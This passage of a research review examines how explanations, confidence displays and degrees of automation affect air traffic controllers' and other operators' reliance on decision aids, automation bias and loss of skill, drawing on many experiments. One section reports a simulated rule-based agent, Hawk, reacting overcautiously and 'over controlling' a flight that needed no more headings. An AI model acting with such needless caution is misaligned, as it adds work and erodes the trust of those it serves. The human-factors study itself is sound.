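Controllers may also turn down explanations because they take time to read. In a project called ARTIMATION, researchers in Toulouse compared three displays of solutions from a genetic algorithm. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, report the results for 21 participants. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, and ten were students about to finish their training. (The paper's abstract gives these two numbers the other way round.)

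Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. The simplest display, called the black box, showed the proposed routes and the instructions in order. A second display added the heat map of explored routes. A third, the storyboard, showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the "limit" solution for a controller who delayed.

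All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box, which they found straightforward and quicker to use. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, though students trusted the advice more than experts did. The black box did show the closest distance between the aircraft, which MAHALO's controllers saw in writing only on the fullest display. The experts therefore already had a fact they probably wanted when they rejected the extra explanation.

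The interviews suggest that experts and students used the advice differently. Experts took their own solution as the standard and judged the advice against it. Students were more willing to give both solutions equal weight, and some began to doubt their own when the system proposed another. This openness would help students correct a wrong solution, but it could also lead them to abandon a right one.

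One controller was reluctant to accept a solution that was not his own because, if something went wrong, he might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly. No explanation of the algorithm would remove this concern, because a controller can understand an advisory and believe that it will work but still have a good reason to choose a plan that is easier to take over.

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of urgent tasks and using them in training or when reviewing events afterwards. Brain activity recorded in the same experiment complicates this advice. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) estimated mental workload from electrical signals at the scalp, and the estimates were lower with the heat map than with the black box for both experts and students. The heat map may have made the solution easier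 to grasp, but participants may also have examined the solution less closely.

Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to use the system with the heat map. The earlier paper reports the opposite, although both papers measured willingness by combining answers on whether participants liked the interface and whether they would like to use it in future. The results are hard to reconcile, so the ratings are weak evidence for either display. The experts' stated preference for the black box is clearer, but that display was also the most like the tools they already knew.

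Spanish controllers in the TAPAS project had similar priorities. Valle and colleagues tested their conflict-resolution tool in a three-day simulation of two sectors above Madrid, at three levels of automation. Controllers wanted to see the flights involved, the time left, the closest distance, one recommended solution and the point where the aircraft should return to its route. They could ask for alternatives. They said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they often had little time and could already understand the situation.

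These controllers cared more that the solutions worked and that they could see a solution's effect before choosing it. Some of their complaints were about the solutions themselves. They wanted the system to stay within what an aircraft could do and to follow basic rules, such as descending a flight that already plans to descend. An explanation might reveal that a proposal breaks such a rule, but it would not improve the proposal.

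The controllers in TAPAS tended to accept any solution that solved the conflict, even if it differed from their own. In MUFASA, controllers at Shannon rejected more than four in ten of their colleagues' workable solutions. The instructions may account for some of this difference, since MUFASA encouraged controllers to find a solution they preferred. In a real operations room, a rule about when to override the system could affect acceptance as much as the display does.

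At the highest of the three levels, the system acted while the controller monitored it. When the prototype malfunctioned at this level, the controllers noticed and took over, as the researchers had expected well-trained people to do. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would weaken the skills they would need to take over.

TAPAS relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions with the controllers. No version of the conflict tool explained its model, so the project could not measure the effect of such explanations. Its evidence shows what controllers said they needed after using a new tool for three days.

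### Transparency and judged competence

Unlike MAHALO and ARTIMATION, one experiment linked transparency to higher trust, but the trust was not well founded. In *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*, Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023) tested an aid that predicted which runway exit a landing aircraft would use and listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. Twelve participants completed 67 trials involving unusual events, while the researchers collected questionnaires, behavioural data and physiological signals.

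Participants who found the aid more transparent trusted it more, even though its predictions were not very accurate. They also showed higher mental load and more complacency, perhaps because reading the explanation took effort but made them feel less need to check the prediction.

The study linked trust to how transparent participants thought the aid was, rather than assigning them more or less transparent displays, so people who already trusted the aid may have rated it as clearer. The task also gave participants less to disagree with than an advisory would, because controllers can compare an advisory with how they would have handled the traffic but can judge a prediction only by whether it is likely to come true.

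Controllers mostly made this second kind of judgement in a study by Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Procter and colleagues asked the controllers to watch the rule-based agent Hawk and the optimising agent Falcon run a simulated sector and say what they were thinking.

The displays exposed errors, including Hawk's overcautious reaction to a slow catch-up. In another case, controllers could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to a flight that could have resumed its own route. They called this "over controlling". The flight was not in danger, but a competent controller would have stopped giving it headings.

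Falcon was harder to follow than Hawk, even though showing Falcon's full plans gave controllers more information than showing Hawk's relevant aircraft. One controller appreciated seeing Falcon's plans for all the other flights but said, "it is a lot to interpret".

Controllers' trust depended on whether they thought the agents were doing the job well. The displays gave them better grounds for judging the agents, and they often judged them unfavourably. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe and transparent but still not earn controllers' trust if its work falls below their professional standards.

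This could still be useful. A controller who learns that Hawk is too cautious about slow catch-ups can discount those warnings and still pay attention to the others. An engineer can also fix the rule.

The findings are preliminary and qualitative. They consist of controllers' remarks during simulated exercises, with no trust scores and no comparison with the same agents without the displays. The controllers were only watching, and they might have noticed fewer of the errors if they had been responsible for the traffic and had only seconds to accept or reject each instruction.

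## What explanations do when the system is wrong

An operator with only seconds to respond may follow a wrong advisory even when the evidence against it is on the screen. Psychologists working with NASA studied this tendency, called automation bias, in flight simulators in the 1990s.

### False fires and missed events

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not announce it. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

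Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits opportunities to make errors of both omission and commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. During preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

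*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half also had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

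| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

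The aid still increased the total number of correct responses. It added about 11 where it worked and led to about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The students would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on any other event.

Too much trust does not adequately explain these errors, because the students on average underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66).

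Workload probably contributed too, since Skitka's students had to follow the target throughout. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that operators become complacent, checking automation too little, when other tasks compete for their attention.

Skitka considers two ways a commission error could happen. People may act without looking for other information, or they may see it and give it too little weight. An explanation that puts the contradicting fact beside the advisory could help someone who would not have looked for it, but would do less for someone who sees the fact and still believes the computer.

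### How an explanation can expose an error or hide it

Suppose the system in the crossing example advises turning A right by 15 degrees to pass 7.4 miles behind B, but its calculation leaves out a third aircraft, C. C is level with A, 8 nautical miles to its south, and flying the same way at the same speed. If A turns, it will be too close to C in about a minute and a half. A display that lists the aircraft included in the calculation would show only B. A controller who can see C on the radar has a good chance of noticing that C is missing from the list.

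Suppose instead that C is not there, but B's reported position is wrong, as in the earlier case where the solution space diagram marked an unsafe heading as free. The explanation that A will pass 7.4 miles behind B would also be wrong, because it uses the same position, and it would make the bad advisory look well founded.

An explanation helps an operator detect an error only if the operator can compare it with information that the error has not affected. Without that comparison, the explanation gives the operator another reason to agree with the system when it is wrong.

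### Arguments for wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

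Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explaining the AI's answer to a beer review or logic question made people more likely to accept it, whether the AI was right or wrong, so their accuracy improved when it was right and fell when it was wrong.

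On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. Experienced controllers might respond the same way to a system that makes elementary errors, but not to one whose errors are subtle.

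For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand to serve as explanations. Participants tended to find these more useful than the AI's own explanations, but did not become significantly more accurate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for explanations in natural language. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode only about 38% to 40% of wrong advice whether or not they saw an explanation.

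Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the combined advice more, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the two agreed. When the two disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions. A control-room display with the message "both conflict models agree" might similarly persuade operators, even if both models used the same faulty radar data.

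### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it is not worth the effort. On this account, a person weighs up three options: accepting the advice, checking it, or solving the problem alone. A simple way to write the costs is:

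- accept: e × L
- check: c
- solve alone: s

Here e is the chance that the advice is wrong and L is the loss if the person accepts wrong advice. The effort of checking is c, and the effort of solving the problem is s. The person chooses whichever costs least. (This assumes that checking always catches an error, and it ignores the work of finding a better answer afterwards.)

Suppose that solving a problem takes 40 units of effort, a mistake does harm equal to 100 units, and the advice is wrong one time in five. Accepting the advice unchecked then has an expected loss of 20 units. People should therefore check it if an explanation reduces the effort of checking to 10 units, but accept it unchecked if the explanation takes 30 units to follow. If the advice is wrong only once in 50 times, the expected loss falls to 2 units, and they should accept it unchecked even when checking takes only 10.

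Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, highlighting the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, presumably because they could solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlighted path.

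People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow. When the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. Another version changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In a further study, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

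This account may explain why Bansal and colleagues found the opposite. Deciding whether an argument about a logic question is sound takes about as much thought as answering the question. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those who judged reviews said they used them to check the AI, compared with 2% of those who answered logic questions.

However, the mazes were a favourable test, because every wrong explanation had a visible flaw and the walls that revealed it were on the screen. The overlooked aircraft C is a similar case, but B's wrong position is like a wall missing from the map itself.

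The account also implies that controllers may not check a system that is almost never wrong, even though the enormous loss from a collision should make them check. They may come to treat the chance of an error as zero, and then even a very easy check will seem a waste of time.

Experiments with simulated drone swarms fit this pattern. In Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, 32 people supervised drones that searched for objects and recommended whether to collect each one. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the good ones but rejected fewer of the bad ones.

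*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020), by the same researchers, separated trust based on reliability from trust based on transparency. Both were associated with greater reliance and faster responses. But people who based their trust on reliability rejected fewer bad recommendations, while those who based it on transparency rejected more. The study had 32 participants and relied mainly on correlations, so it does not prove that transparency caused the difference. The larger experiment by Gegoff and colleagues found no such benefit from transparency.

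### Talking to the system

A language model can answer an operator's questions about an alert, which should make the explanation easier to use but may also make the alert easier to believe. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a chat interface with a conventional dashboard for investigating possible cyberattacks on drones.

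The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts and made a decision before and after using the interface. The detection system was right on 14 of the alerts and wrong on six. A third of the participants saw only the system's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The rest could ask questions of a language model that used the same methods to produce its answers.

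| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the system's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants who used the chat almost always gave up a correct first decision when the system disagreed. They rated their trust at 4.23, compared with 4.20 for the dashboard, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed this.

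Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy over the verdict alone, but the chat group's 71% was barely above the 70% that participants would have scored by accepting every verdict.

The fall in relative self-reliance is uncertain, partly because the measure counts only alerts on which the participant was initially right and the system was wrong, at most six per person. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that the dashboard group accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts, the same as the verdict-only group, and the chat group accepted slightly more, about 4.8. The researchers also tested for differences among the three groups but did not test the chat group directly against the dashboard group.

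Still, the direction is consistent with earlier work. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises studies in which explanations made people rely more on language models, and expressions of uncertainty made them rely less. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident style as true ones. A strange value may be easier to notice in a chart than in a paragraph describing the chart.

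### Making people think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that show how certain the model is. Designers call the first kind cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a mandatory pause interrupts a hasty decision.

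*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's advice immediately. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. An AI suggested an ingredient and explained the suggested substitutes, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

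| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because the forcing functions also made people reject more good advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by user preference would probably have picked a worse one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, warns that too much interruption can add to mental load and reduce performance.

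Showing confidence takes much less of the operator's time. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the 25 reviews with lower confidence in each set of 50 contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Someone with time to check only half of the answers could therefore have looked at nearly all the wrong ones. Some participants accepted the AI's answer only when its confidence was above about 80% or 90%.

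Relying on confidence figures works only if they are accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures before using them. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included wrong verdicts with high confidence so that participants could not rely on the number alone. Tatasciore and colleagues found that confidence figures can also raise or lower how often people accept advice without making them better at judging it.

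Bansal and colleagues tested a display that added an explanation for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

Training takes no time at the moment of decision. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the monitoring task alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group only that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group that they had to. A third group was told to check and also taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. The third group followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for the first group. The order to check did not significantly help on its own, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

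Even the group that had been taught about automation bias followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as the others. They had only just had the training, so the experiment could not show whether the effect would last for months. Practice with examples of the system's actual failures might work better, because it would teach operators where to look for errors. The British controllers Procter and Rouncefield interviewed had gained this kind of knowledge on the job.

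### With less than a minute to act

A fixed delay is the hardest of these remedies to justify for a controller. In the crossing example, delaying the advisory by 30 seconds reduces the distance at which A passes B from 7.4 to 6.6 nautical miles. A 30-second delay is acceptable when the aircraft are five minutes from meeting, but dangerous when they are one minute away.

Asking controllers for their own decision first adds less work if they have already made one. But the controllers at Shannon took only five or six seconds to respond to an advisory, so entering a separate solution might take longer than the decision itself. A less demanding version would show the conflict first and the advisory only on request, giving controllers a chance to form a plan before seeing the computer's.

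The drawback of a button is that some controllers would never press it and would miss good advice. Busy controllers might instead press it immediately, before thinking about the conflict. At Shannon, controllers accepted more advisories in heavy traffic, so the button would offer the least protection when they most needed it.

When a controller has little time to decide, showing the system's confidence works better than giving a longer explanation, provided that engineers have checked the confidence figures against the system's past accuracy. If a warning appears only when confidence is low, the controller can read it in a second and see which advisories need attention. Controllers will probably also reject some good advisories because of the warning, but this matters little if they have another safe turn ready.

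Training beforehand, combined with a display that makes errors easy to see, is probably best for such short decisions. The maze studies suggest drawing A's predicted path among the surrounding traffic rather than describing it in a paragraph or a chat. If the system has left out C, a line running towards C should be easy to spot as an error, much like a maze path that goes through a wall. This inference comes from studies of students and online volunteers, and controllers may respond differently.

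None of these measures would reveal that B's position was wrong. A controller who thought first would plan from the same radar picture as the system, and a confidence figure calculated from that picture could still be high. To catch the error, the controller or the system would need B's position from another source, such as a second radar or the pilot.

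## How the operator's share of the decision affects attention, trust and skill

A controller needs time to check an aircraft's position against a second radar. The aircraft flies straight on during the check if the system only proposes a turn, but it may already be turning if the system acts on its own.

### Four arrangements for one conflict

In the crossing example, A and B will meet in five minutes, and turning A right by 15 degrees now takes it behind B at a distance of 7.4 nautical miles. Each minute of delay reduces that distance by about 1.5 miles, so the turn keeps the aircraft at least 5 miles apart only if A begins it within about 97 seconds. The table compares four ways of dividing the decision. In the veto arrangement, the system waits 15 seconds before acting, as it did in the Shannon experiment.

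| Arrangement | What the controller must know | By when | What an explanation can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Which aircraft are in conflict and which turns would work | 97 seconds for this turn; later, A needs a larger one | Show which headings are free (there is no advice to explain) |
| System proposes, controller approves | Whether this turn is safe and suits the other traffic | 97 seconds | Help the controller accept, change or reject the turn |
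| System acts unless vetoed | The same | 15 seconds | Give a reason to stop the turn, if it is very short |
| System acts, controller monitors | Whether the system is still working, and how to separate the aircraft by hand | Before the system's error becomes dangerous | Help the controller notice the error and take over |

The controller has to judge the same proposal under approval and veto. If a distracted controller doesn't respond, the conflict remains under approval, but A turns under veto. A veto system therefore protects against inattention when the advice is good but makes inattention dangerous when the advice is bad.

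A controller who is monitoring the system may face a harder problem than the original conflict. Suppose the system has again overlooked C, the aircraft 8 miles south of A. Once A turns, the controller has about a minute and a half before A and C are too close. Turning A back to its old heading after one minute avoids C, but A will pass 1.7 miles from B less than four minutes later. The controller now also has to solve the original conflict between A and B, with less time and perhaps without having thought about it.

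An explanation can still help here if it shows what caused the problem. In one of the nuclear simulator experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, licensed operators rated their situation awareness higher when the system reported what had failed and why, but not when it reported only what had failed.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four similar arrangements on one task. The 41 participants, most with little or no drone experience, worked with four simulated drones that searched for soldiers. In the manual condition, the participant classified each soldier the drones found as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, the drone also suggested a class. In the consent condition, the drone preselected a class and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone classified the soldier itself and the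 participant could review and correct the result afterwards, which is closer to monitoring than to a 15-second veto.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route for a convoy | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Identification was significantly better and workload significantly lower in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. But participants left the most classification errors uncorrected in the veto condition. Advice hardly helped, perhaps because participants still had to examine each picture and select a class themselves. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

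Each mission lasted five minutes and contained only two wrong classifications, so the experiment provides little evidence about attention over a whole shift and none about how years of approving or monitoring affect people's skill.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described that longer-term problem in a short paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation removes the practice operators need to take over from it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

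1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong.
2. Taking over requires practised control skills, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. Operators develop and keep these mainly by controlling the process.
4. Automation stops them from controlling it.
5. Automation therefore leaves operators with a task that they become less able to do.

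The up-to-date picture disappears fastest. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller who discovers that the system has overlooked C has about a minute. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is behaving unusually, so they demand more skill than normal work.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can be added, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

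If the computer does the job because it decides better than people can, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge anticipated the case for interpretable models by arguing that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn little from a display so clear that they never have to think about it. If so, an explanation could help a controller approve an advisory but make them less able to resolve a later conflict alone.

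The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because automation rarely removes all practice. A controller who approves advisories still watches the traffic and sometimes rejects an advisory. However, Bainbridge thought that following advice gave operators no practice in working out what to do. The third step has exceptions, since simulators can replace some of the lost practice. The conclusion matters less where a process can shut itself down safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

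### Performance when automation works and when it fails

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve routine work but leave people worse at coping when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that found this pattern.

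The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes on a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage. The table shows the average rank correlation between degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises.

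| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose or carry out an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. In air traffic control, a conflict alert only analyses information, while an advisory also helps to choose an action. The result suggests that advisories may weaken a controller's response to failure even if the controller approves every one, but six experiments are too few to establish the size of the effect.

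The method also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, and most participants were students. Some experiments found no trade-off.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied people doing a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been using the lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those who had been using the higher degree.

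*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a different result for licensed nuclear operators. Crews carried out procedures in a full-scale plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the researchers did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance during failures. They warn against applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In a related paper, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make predictions based on simple experiments unreliable, no matter how many such experiments supported them.

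Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, while the computerised procedure system kept working. A working system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but the experiment does not show how the crew would cope if the system gave them a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also object that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. They add that the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

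The two sides partly describe different emergencies. The nuclear result is more relevant when a pilot does something unexpected while the advisory system is working. When the system itself overlooks C, the meta-analysis is more relevant. Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the lumberjack effect applies to professionals in real work settings is still an open question.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

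Airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, so their flying offers more direct evidence about skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and steer by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, off. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average error in those cases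 was nearly 4,700 feet.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had strayed from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Mind wandering while using automation was associated with performance on the thinking tasks. This fits the researchers' view that pilots keep these skills by actively following what the automation does, but an association among 16 pilots is weak evidence of cause and effect.

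*Flying the Needles* (2016) found clearer signs of decline in steering by hand. In that study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 10 knots or 300 feet, while the later study averaged the pilots' deviations from the correct path, so it could detect smaller ones.

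Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so other differences between long-haul and short-haul pilots may have contributed. The finding about thinking is more worrying for air traffic control, because controllers need little fine manual skill and most of their work consists of keeping track, planning and recognising that something is wrong.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

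### Advice that the operator can adjust

Some systems let operators change an advisory as well as approve or reject it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied whether this option makes people more willing to use a system. Participants forecast students' test scores and could use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. More of them chose the model when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. Allowing larger changes made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control over the result but not necessarily a lot.

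Professionals may also want some control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. This is a single anecdote, and it doesn't show whether a small amount of control would have satisfied them. Controllers in the MAHALO experiment often made small adjustments to advisories, but the experiment always allowed adjustments, so it cannot show whether the option made them use the system more.

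The effect may be weaker in controllers. They can already ignore an advisory, so permission to change one gives them less additional control than it gave the forecasters. They are also more confident in their own skill, and changing an advised heading may take about as long as choosing one.

Small adjustments are also riskier in air traffic control. A slightly worse forecast usually does only slightly more harm, but reducing the turn in the crossing example from 15 degrees to 10 cuts the distance between A and B to 4.9 miles, below the legal minimum. The display should therefore recalculate the distance as the controller changes the heading. This is a good use for an explanation because the controller wants to know the distance at that moment. It might also preserve some skill, since the controller has to think about what the turn is for.

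### Keeping operators attentive and in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. British controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, but they may get less practice in those hours if a system proposes solutions for them. Suppose a controller handles six conflicts an hour, or 84 in 14 hours. If the system proposes a solution to each one and the controller accepts nine out of ten, he or she works out only about eight solutions a month alone. Requiring a minimum number of unaided solutions would protect the skill better than requiring a minimum number of hours.

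Procter and Rouncefield expect the risk to be greatest if an AI agent controls the sector and the controller only supervises. They suggest rotating controllers between roles, keeping some hands-on work, and training controllers in the agent's methods and limits. Rotation works only if some roles still involve making decisions, because moving from supervising one agent to supervising another would give controllers little practice at making them.

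Simulators can expose operators to events that are rare in normal work. Bainbridge thought that a primitive simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need to practise general strategies for unfamiliar problems. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators meet so few problems at work.

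Another approach is to change the division of work during the shift. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* describes a simulator with two levels of automation. At the high level, the system resolves conflicts itself. When the controller's vigilance drops, the system switches to the low level. There, it highlights aircraft that it expects to be in conflict within 60 seconds, and the controller has to act. It also highlights any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it, which takes an airliner at 480 knots about 11 seconds.

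However, this design hands work to controllers when they are least alert. Bainbridge pointed out that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling. Returning tasks when traffic is quiet, well before a conflict is expected, would be safer than waiting until one is a minute away.

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024) argues for dividing the work by flight instead of by task. The controller would handle some aircraft from start to finish and the system would handle the others. This could preserve more skill than approving advisories, because the controller would still detect conflicts, choose solutions and give instructions. But if the controller handled aircraft A and the system handled aircraft B, they would need a clear rule for which aircraft had to give way.

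Designers can also keep operators involved by showing them the situation before the advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. All participants then judged the planned landing, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

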